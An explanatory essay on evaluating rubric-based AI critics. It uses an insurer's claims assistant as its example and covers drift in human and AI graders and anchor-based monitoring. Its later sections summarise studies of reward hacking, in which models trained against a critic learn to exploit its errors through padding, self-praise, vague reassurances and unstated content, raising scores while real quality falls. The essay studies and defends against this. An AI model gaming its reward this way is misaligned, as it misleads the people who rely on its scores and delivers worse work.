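Suppose a claims handler grading replies for completeness at first fails any reply that leaves out the policy excess. After reading 200 mediocre replies, the handler begins to pass some that omit it. Perhaps the handler has learned that customers can find the excess elsewhere, or perhaps a slightly better reply now looks good by comparison.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports how people's judgements changed when something became rare. When blue dots became rare in a series ranging from blue to purple, people began to call purple dots blue. When unethical requests became rare, people began to judge harmless ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

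If good replies are rare, handlers' idea of a good reply may widen in the same way to include mediocre ones. The effect could also make handlers stricter. As the assistant improves and promises become rare, handlers may start to see promises in harmless sentences, so the recorded failure rate could stay level despite the improvement.

But rarity can also have the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in many studies, mostly of visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that the direction can depend on whether people get right-or-wrong feedback after each item. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when fractures were rare, though the difference between the groups was only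 just significant. The insurer therefore can't predict which way its handlers will drift and has to measure the drift.

Slipping replies a handler has already graded back into the queue could show whether the handler's standard has moved. Suppose the handler originally passed 10 of 40 borderline replies and now passes 22, having changed 14 verdicts from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. If the changes were random and equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. The standard has almost certainly moved. The cause isn't clear from these counts, but further checks could help identify it.

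| Check | If the handler learned something | If expectations fell |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the 40 replies after a week and a batch of good replies | The new verdicts mostly hold | The old verdicts mostly return |
| Look at the other criteria | Only completeness changes | Pass rates rise on several criteria |
| Ask for a reason and give it to a colleague who hasn't read the 200 | The colleague accepts it | The reason is only that other replies are worse |
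| Follow up customers who received the newly passed replies | They ask about the excess no more than others | They ask about it more often |

The customers' behaviour is the best evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's grading standard, although some customers may not notice the omission until they claim. Fatigue is another possibility. Research cited in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotators' work gets worse with longer sessions and repetition. A tired handler would probably make more mistakes in both directions and recover after a rest.

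The handler's own confidence is weak evidence, since it could rise in either case. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators became faster and more confident, but their labels are better evidence of learning. The number of technique labels hardly changed (1,821 before and 1,816 after), so the annotators hadn't simply become more or less willing to apply them. They often replaced a broad label with a more specific one, and the experts listed more consequences of each attempt at influence.

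Markiewicz and colleagues also found that a model given 30 examples with the later labels did slightly better than one given the earlier labels, scoring 0.536 instead of 0.521 on a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence because the same annotators made the test labels in the two weeks between the earlier and later labels. The later labels may match the test labels better because the annotators had formed habits, good or bad.

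Even if the handler's expectations did fall, the insurer might still choose to send mediocre replies because the alternative is a day's wait. It can do this and still grade those replies as incomplete. If it changes its definition of "complete" instead, its records will show an improvement that never happened.

### When labels go out of date

When a criterion changes for good reason, people's earlier labels become unreliable references. Suppose handlers have labelled 1,000 replies and failed 20 for promising cover. They then decide that implied promises such as "you should be fine" also count, so another 10 replies should have failed. The table compares a critic that follows the old criterion perfectly with one that follows the new one perfectly.

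| | Agreement with old labels | Agreement with new labels | Fail recall on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic following the old criterion | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Critic following the new criterion | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Anyone choosing between the critics by the old labels would pick the one that misses a third of the promises. Tuning on those labels would also train a critic to ignore the revision. The agreement rates differ by only one point, so the insurer could easily overlook the problem.

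Attune, the tool that Chopra and colleagues built, lets users save their own scores for selected items and tracks a critic's accuracy on them as the criteria change. This accuracy measure is useful as long as the user's standard stays the same. If the user's standard has changed, a fall in accuracy may mean that the critic has improved and the saved scores are now wrong. It may also mean that the critic has changed, which the next section covers.

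Zhang and colleagues tested whether relying on outdated ratings does harm when an AI evaluator selects research ideas. They tuned the evaluator to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the human idea that each person rated again, unchanged, rose by 0.44. They therefore conclude that the gain disappeared once they allowed for drift in the ratings. The evidence is weak, because each person rated only one repeated idea and the corrected change could plausibly be anything from −0.77 to +0.45 points. Repeating an unchanged item is still an easy way to avoid mistaking more generous raters for better outputs.

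When a criterion changes, an organisation can sometimes recheck only part of its labelled set. Widening the definition of a promise can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so the handlers need to recheck only the replies they passed. They can search for those that mention cover and read them first, then read a random sample of the rest to see whether the search missed any. If they narrow the definition, they need to recheck only the replies they failed. If a rewording might change verdicts in both directions, they need to recheck both groups.

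This works only if the records show which criterion each reply failed and which version of the rubric was in force. A single thumbs-down, as in EvalGen, records neither, and several participants in that study asked to grade each criterion separately. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of documentation guidelines for teams that use AI critics, also recommends considering where the criteria were first defined and whether they still apply in a new setting. Each of the insurer's labels should include the handler's verdict on each criterion, the rubric version and the date. With these details, the handlers can find the labels that an approved change to a criterion affects without regrading everything.

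## How a critic changes while its criteria stay the same

Critic drift is a change in a critic's verdicts on the same outputs under the same rubric. It usually happens because the model behind the critic has changed, as when an upgrade made MagicSchool's factual-accuracy critic fail most responses overnight. Edits to the instructions around the rubric can also cause it.

A change like MagicSchool's is obvious. Suppose instead that the insurer's pass rate falls from 93% to 89% over two weeks. Either the assistant is writing worse replies or the critic has become stricter, and the insurer can't tell which from the pass rate. A wrong guess could lead it to withdraw a good version of the assistant or ignore a real decline. Critic drift can also hide a decline, because the pass rate could stay at 93% if the critic became more lenient as the replies got worse.

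Human reviewers create the same ambiguity. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first, and the agent's raw scores levelled off. After correcting for the reviewers' strictness, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

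The correction assumes that each reviewer's standard stayed constant. If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve when it hadn't. So Zhang and Esposito also checked support tickets, which don't depend on the reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues.

### How much critics change

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models use the same rubric to score 977 Portuguese school essays, each out of 1,000 points. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions. The table shows how far each version's average score was from the average human score.

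| Older and newer version | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | −101 | −56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −56 | −189 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −127 | −147 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 |

One update made Claude Sonnet more lenient and the next made it much stricter, so an organisation can't predict the direction of a change from the previous update. Drift can also be an improvement, as with the newer Nova model, which came much closer to the human scores. Correlation with human scores would reveal little of this drift, because it stayed between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

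These models are now old, and an organisation would normally know when it switched between named versions. But providers can also change a model without renaming it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers. Each service returned the probabilities of the most likely first words or word fragments of its reply, and software compared them from one day to the next.

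In just over four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three involved open-weight models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 services. No provider confirmed a change. New hardware or software can shift the probabilities they measured, so a shift doesn't mean that a critic's verdicts would change.

The check costs about 14 cents a year per service, but only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output, and reports trying it on 131 services. The insurer could use either method to decide when to test its critic, but it would still need to check whether the verdicts had changed.

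### Anchors and a running bet

An anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with fixed human labels. The current critic rescores these outputs at regular intervals. Because the outputs stay the same, changes in the assistant can't affect their scores. If the scores shift by more than chance would explain, the critic must have changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses this fact in a monitor with two alarms. The main alarm looks for a fall in the quality of live outputs. To save money, a cheap critic scores all of them and a strong critic scores only a sample, and prediction-powered inference combines the two. The anchor alarm looks for a change in the strong critic:

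1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchors and the strong critic scores them, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. At a fixed interval, such as every tenth live output, software draws an anchor at random and the current critic scores it again.
3. Software calculates the gap between the critic's score y and the human label h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1: g = (y − h + 1) / 2.
4. Software compares g with q, the average gap when monitoring started, and updates its evidence that the critic has changed.

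If the critic and the label agree, g is 0.5. The critic needn't agree with people at the start, because only a change from q counts.

The evidence works like a gambler's winnings. For each criterion, software bets separately that the critic has become harsher and that it has become more lenient. Each bet starts with a stake of 1, and every anchor multiplies it:

- harsher: 1 + λ(q − g)
- more lenient: 1 − λ(q − g)

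Here λ is the size of the bet, which software sets using only earlier anchors. Suppose q is 0.50 and λ is 0.5 for both bets. Handlers gave an anchor 0.75 for completeness, and the critic now gives it 0.55, so g is 0.40. The evidence for a harsher critic grows by a factor of 1 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 1.05, while the evidence for a more lenient one shrinks by a factor of 0.95. (One sentence in Li's paper gives the two directions the other way round, but the formula there matches this one.)

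If the critic hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200 units, however long the game lasts. This result, called Ville's inequality, lets the team check the evidence after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm.

With R criteria there are 2R bets, so to keep the total risk of a false alarm within α, the alarm sounds when any bet reaches

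2R / α

For five criteria and a 5% risk, that is 10 / 0.05, or 200. If every anchor multiplied the evidence by 1.05, the alarm would sound after 109 anchors, because 1.05¹⁰⁹ is about 204. At one anchor per ten replies, the insurer would have handled about 1,090 replies by then. Real evidence rises and falls, so the delay varies.

An ordinary significance test lacks this protection. If a team tests at the 5% level after every new score, each test is another chance for a false alarm. Li ran a rolling test of this kind, which the paper calls the industry default, on the same anchor scores. The rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

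### Deciding which one changed

A stricter critic also lowers the scores of live outputs, so the main alarm may sound before the anchor alarm does. Li's rule therefore waits for a set number of outputs, called the guard window, before blaming the product:

- "None": neither alarm has sounded.
- "Judge": the anchor alarm has sounded, either without the main alarm or no later than the end of the guard window that follows it.
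- "System": the main alarm has sounded, and the guard window has ended without an anchor alarm.

When the product and the critic have both changed, the rule is meant to return "judge", because the team must deal with the change in the critic before it can trust the main alarm.

The proofs guarantee that if the critic hasn't changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most α, however long monitoring lasts. They don't limit the chance that the rule wrongly attributes a change in the critic to the product. Li claims such a limit in the conclusion, but the paper's results contradict it. With 50 anchors and one re-scored per 20 outputs, the rule made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs, because the main alarm sounded long before the anchor alarm. To prevent this, the anchors have to produce evidence as quickly as the main monitor does.

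### Results on two real changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers, scored on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries, scored on four. Each run simulated a stream of 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. The critic re-scored one of 200 anchors for every five outputs. The permitted false-alarm risk was 10%, so the anchor alarm sounded at 100 for the answers.

In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong critic without any signal to the monitor, and gave slightly higher scores on most criteria. In the other test, the model stayed the same, but its prompt was stricter and included an instruction to choose the lower score when undecided between two. The table shows how often the verdict was "judge", the correct answer under the rule.

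| Change to the critic | Guard window | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Makes no difference | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | 50 outputs | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 150 outputs | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | 300 outputs | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The new model tests detection but not attribution, because it was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores. The rule could therefore hardly have attributed the change to the product. On the chatbot answers, the anchor alarm typically sounded after about 500 outputs, or 100 anchors. Another comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% instead of 100%, perhaps because it excludes two runs in which the alarm sounded before the change.

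The stricter prompt is the main test of attribution. It lowered scores more on the summaries than on the answers, which made the change easier to identify. Li reports a perfect result of 240 out of 240, but the detailed results list only 120 runs.

In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the product had also got worse. On the chatbot answers, 53 of the 110 correct verdicts come from those runs, and each of those 53 left a real decline unreported. After a "judge" verdict, the insurer should therefore have handlers read a sample of recent replies before assuming the assistant is fine.

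All the runs reuse the same stored scores and the same two changes. They show that the method can catch changes of about this size, but 60 of 60 is not its detection rate for a provider's future changes.

Li puts the monitor's cost at about 64% of the cost of scoring every output with the strong critic. The cheap critic accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the strong critic's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. On the chatbot answers, the cost rose to between 68% and 71% with the 300-output guard window, which gave the best attribution. The monitor still missed 17 of 60 real declines in the product when the critic hadn't changed. A version costing 21% missed most of these declines.

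The insurer's critic already scores every reply, so adding one anchor per ten replies would raise the number of calls by 10%.

### Two problems in live use

An unchanged critic in Li's simulations always returns the score stored for an anchor, so q is exact. A live critic may score the same reply differently each time. If the insurer measured q from a single run, the estimate would be slightly wrong, and over months of betting even a small error could cause a false alarm. Scoring the whole anchor set several times at the start would reduce the error.

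A long period without change may also slow detection. Software sets each bet from the average of past gaps. If it uses all of them, a year of stable scores will outweigh the first weeks after a change. In Li's simulations, the changes came after only about 60 anchors. The insurer could restart the bets every few months, but each restart adds a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

### What anchors cannot show

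Anchors can't show that people's intent has changed. Suppose the handlers start to count implied promises, but nobody updates the rubric. The critic's verdicts on the anchors and the anchors' old labels both stay the same, so no alarm sounds even though the critic no longer does what the insurer wants. If the insurer does update the rubric, the alarm may sound because the critic is correctly following the new rule. After an approved change, handlers need to recheck the anchors' labels, and the insurer needs to measure q again.

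The critic may also have changed only on kinds of output missing from the anchor set. If every anchor concerns water or storm damage, a critic that has become lenient about theft claims will look unchanged. Including a few theft replies may not be enough, because Li's method pools all topics. If a sixth of the anchors concern theft and their scores rise by 0.12, the average rises by only 0.02, which is less than most of the shifts in the new-model test.

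Opposite changes can cancel out even within one topic. A new critic might reject five acceptable replies that the old one passed, and pass five promises that the old one caught. The average gap would stay the same, but fail recall would fall. In Li's new-model test, the average correctness score changed by only 0.008, yet the old and new critics gave the same score to 70% of the answers. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

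The insurer can guard against this by tracking the anchors that handlers accepted separately from those they rejected. The set also needs far more promises than a random sample of live replies would contain.

Human labels aren't strictly necessary for detecting a change in the critic's average score. The labels never change, so any lasting shift in the average gap between them and the critic's scores comes from the critic. The labels can make the gaps less noisy, and they show whether the new verdicts are closer to people's, as with the newer Nova model, or further away.

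### Anchor papers for human examiners

Exam boards had this problem with human raters long before AI critics existed. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) defines rater drift as change in how raters interpret and use established scoring criteria, which is nearly the definition of critic drift.

In England, senior examiners agree marks for a selection of students' answers, called seeds. Most exam boards mix these into on-screen marking without telling the examiner which they are. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the marking, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), boards may pause and retrain examiners whose marks differ greatly from the agreed ones, and may check and correct their earlier marking.

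Seeds test each examiner against an agreed standard. The main US national school assessment also compares scoring across years by giving current scorers answers that earlier scorers have already marked, according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. Under the rule in NCES's *t test*, scoring stopped if the t statistic for the difference between old and new scores fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. That rule stops scoring in about 15% of comparisons where nothing is wrong. Over ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false stop would be about 80%. The rolling test has the same weakness.

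The choice of papers to rescore can also create apparent drift. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the usual analysis can indicate stricter scoring, more lenient scoring or no change, depending on how many papers with each original score the sample includes. They say the same issues arise when comparing an automated scoring engine with its successor.

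The insurer could have this problem if it built its anchor set from 50 replies that the critic failed and 50 that it passed. If ten of the fails were one-off mistakes and all the passes were stable, the same critic would probably fail only about 40 replies the next time and would seem to have become more lenient. The insurer should instead score the anchors again after choosing them and use the new scores as the baseline.

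An exam board can retrain an examiner who has drifted, but the insurer may not be able to get its old critic back. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4. Sunkavalli recommends choosing dated model versions where providers offer them and re-scoring anchors on a schedule. For four of the five version changes, scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions had at least an 86% chance of detecting the change. The smallest change needed about 100 essays.

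If the old version is no longer available, the insurer can adjust the new one's scores. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how much each model's average differed from the human average, then subtracted the difference. This removed almost all of the false 133-point fall between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. It helped much less with individual essays, where the typical error across all the models fell only from 191 points to 160. For Nova Lite, one of the strictest models, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark. Handlers would therefore have to test the new critic's verdicts before it screened replies again.

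## What happens when a model is trained against a critic

So far the critic has judged replies the assistant would have written anyway, or at most sent one back for another draft. If the insurer uses the critic's score to train the assistant, the score becomes a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the insurer wants. Training raises the score whether or not the quality improves.

Most of the studies below train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the critic scores them all. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write answers like those that scored below it. If an answer scored well because of the critic's mistake, training reinforces it as much as a good answer with the same score.

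A critic's rare mistakes can therefore become common. Suppose one draft in 100 ends with "we'll guide you through the rest", and the critic wrongly accepts that sentence in place of the missing details. In last month's replies, the mistake shifts the pass rate by at most one percentage point. But if each round of training raises the odds of such a draft by a tenth, about half of all drafts will end that way after 48 rounds.

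Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested which mistakes a model exploits first. Before training, they multiplied how often the model produced each flawed pattern by how often the critic accepted it. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs, and the first pattern to spread always had the highest product. The critic's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only six of those runs. The model was small and hardly ever produced the patterns naturally, so the researchers first taught it to produce them. When they didn't, the model exploited none within 300 steps.

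The product is the share of drafts that contain a given flaw and pass anyway. The insurer can estimate it by having claims handlers read a sample of passed drafts before training starts. The flaw they find most often is probably the one that training will increase first.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats overoptimisation as an extreme case of this law, in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

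The classic measurements, now mainly of historical interest, come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model played the part of people, and other models learned from its labels to serve as proxies. When software generated n outputs and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score changed by

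d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen outputs have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance.

Training against the proxy also made the gold score rise and then fall. Choosing the best of many drafts had a similar effect, so an organisation can run into this problem without training anything.

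The problem persists. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on human ratings, warned in November about models learning to game their grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He expects better graders to help only for the next few model generations (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

### The exploitation rate

Gao and colleagues' proxies gave each output a single score without explaining it. A rubric might seem harder to exploit because it says what earns credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. ("Reward hacking" means raising the reward without achieving what it stands for.)

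The small model Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the reward came from a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and in others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers against the same criteria, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak critic agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong critic agreed on 92% in both fields.

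Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training critic now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. They then calculated:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the critic newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 78 of them, the rate is 39%.

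| Training critic | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15% to 21% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

The rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real improvements become rarer. In both cases, further training brings mostly false gains. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-critic medical run with models two and four times as large, the rate again rose by about 25 points.

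On HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in training, the model trained with the weak critic still improved at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The paper says it lost a quarter of its gain, but the reported scores put the loss at about a fifth. The strong-critic model reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The training score kept rising almost to the end, so the decline could not be detected from it. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal for when to stop training that doesn't require a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and software measures how likely the same model would be to write them without it. That likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

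### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 verdicts in which the training critic gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples here come from the insurer.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the reply says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion partly met | 36% | States the excess and explains when the customer pays it | "Your excess is £250." |
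| Unstated content credited | 35% | Says that a claims handler will decide the claim | "We'll be in touch once we've looked at your photos." |
| Imprecise matching | 29% | Says that the policy excludes slow leaks | "Some water damage isn't covered." |

The weak critic made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking rubrics. That may be too strong, since OpenAI made both critics and the models that described and sorted the errors. At least the first type of error is easy to fix by splitting a compound criterion into parts and dividing its weight between them.

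Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether critics give credit for content that a response doesn't state. They had GPT-5.5 remove whatever the criterion required from 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the generic statements instead, the critics gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of giving credit by only 11 percentage points more than removing the generic statements did.

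Both are inexpensive models, and GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content. But inexpensive models are often used as critics in training because the critic has to judge every answer. The insurer could run the same test on its own critic before using it as a reward.

### Critic error and rubric omission

Omissions from the rubric can also lead training to reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions against the strong critic, to separate the effect of these omissions from that of critic error. The panel models judged the answers to 500 questions twice, once with the rubric and once without.

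They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
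| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness rose, while answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. This is partly because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% concerned errors or things to avoid. People can list what a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

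The explanation is plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and things to avoid, the overall rating fell by just 0.24. That fits the explanation, though HealthBench's questions are also different.

The judgements made without a rubric weren't neutral either, because the prompt told the models to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original model, and no person judged these pairs. The experiment shows convincingly that the rubric scores and the panel's broader judgement diverged, but not that patients or physicians would prefer the original answers by the same margin.

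The insurer can run similar comparisons. If the trained assistant scores well with the insurer's critic but badly with a stronger critic using the same rubric, the insurer needs a better critic. If it scores well with both critics, but handlers who judge the replies as a whole prefer the old version, the insurer needs a better rubric. Some runs need both, because training against the strong critic only reduced the fall in overall quality on medical questions from 2.26 points to 0.95.

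### A panel made of models

The exploitation rate counts an error whenever a panel of three AI models overrules another model, but all three could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's verdicts against those of experts, about 3,200 each in medicine and science. They used macro F1 to measure agreement, as OpenAI did for HealthBench's critic.

| Compared with experts | Medicine | Science |
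|---|---|---|
| Single panel models | 0.797 to 0.809 | 0.794 to 0.813 |
| Whole panel, unanimous rejection | 0.805 | 0.803 |
| Strong training critic | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| Weak training critic | 0.763 | 0.745 |

The panel is a competent grader, and it is better than the weak critic when both are judged against the experts' verdicts. This supports the finding that training against the weak critic produced many false credits.

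But the strong critic matches the experts about as well as the panel does. These results give little reason to think the panel is usually right when the two disagree, so the rates of 15% to 28% for the strong critic may include many of the panel's own mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a conservative lower bound because one panel model's approval is enough to clear a credit. That would hold only if unanimous rejections were nearly always right, and a macro F1 of 0.80 doesn't show that they are.

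The experts also judged answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by a model trained against a critic. A constant bias in the panel couldn't make the exploitation rate rise, but the rate could rise if the panel makes more mistakes on longer answers. Experts would have to grade a sample of the trained models' answers to check whether this explains the rise. The insurer's handlers would likewise need to label replies from the trained assistant.

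### A testbed with planted flaws

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) largely avoid the question of which critic is right by introducing the flaw themselves. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the critic's ordinary score whenever a response has a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. Software records the ordinary score separately, so the researchers can see when the reward rises but the ordinary score does not.

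Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Exploitation developed in six of the eight runs. They dated its onset to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency in high-scoring responses passed set thresholds. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478 and came sooner for features that already tended to appear in good responses.

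Training with the bonus for self-praise reduced the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without a bonus raised it to 47.4. The bonuses for certain words and for blessings did less harm, leaving the score at 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find when the exploitation began, using only the training records. It compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the starting point. With its best model, the agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by between 33 and 70, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

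These cases are easier than those an organisation is likely to face. Each run contained a single planted feature that software could count, whereas vagueness learned by an assistant is much harder to detect. All six runs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, while keeping at least three. The method leaves out the same criteria for every answer to a question, so the answers' scores stay comparable. It needs no extra calls to the critic.

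GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, periodically used every criterion to grade answers to questions from separate tests. The table shows the average scores it gave late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
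| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. The largest model's best medical score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. Dropout is therefore most useful to a team that has no better judge or other signal for finding the peak, since a team that could stop at the peak would do almost as well without dropout.

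Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late medical score than dropping none. An alternative method, which gives more weight to the criteria where answers differ most, did worse still, scoring 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

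Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups at a time, which improved scores late in training in both subjects at every model size.

The insurer should exempt its ban on promising cover from dropout. Otherwise, half of the training steps would reward replies without checking them for promises. Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody has written.

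### Revising the rubric

One way to find omissions in a rubric is to attack it before training. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still poor, another confirms the defect, and a third repairs the rubric. In one example, the rubric requires only the name of France's capital, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

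Rubrics repaired this way picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Models trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The insurer could similarly ask a handler to write the worst reply that would still pass.

Even a repaired rubric can miss behaviour that appears only during training. *DR Tulu*, which Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, adds rules against new forms of reward hacking as it detects them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between responses. In a test that included none of the added criteria, a model trained this way beat one trained on a fixed human-written rubric.

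*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a second model to write the rubric as the main model improves. It argues that a fixed rubric may be so strict early in training that every response scores badly and the model has little to learn from. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also adapts the model and the rubric together, and reports that the criteria became more concrete.

A rubric revised from the model's own responses may shift towards whatever the model already does. Fan and Yoon guard against this by letting revisions clarify the initial rubric's wording but not change its requirements. For instance, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". Their software accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on separate responses and a further review confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. The critic also scores whether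 a response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it, and only the lowest of the three scores counts.

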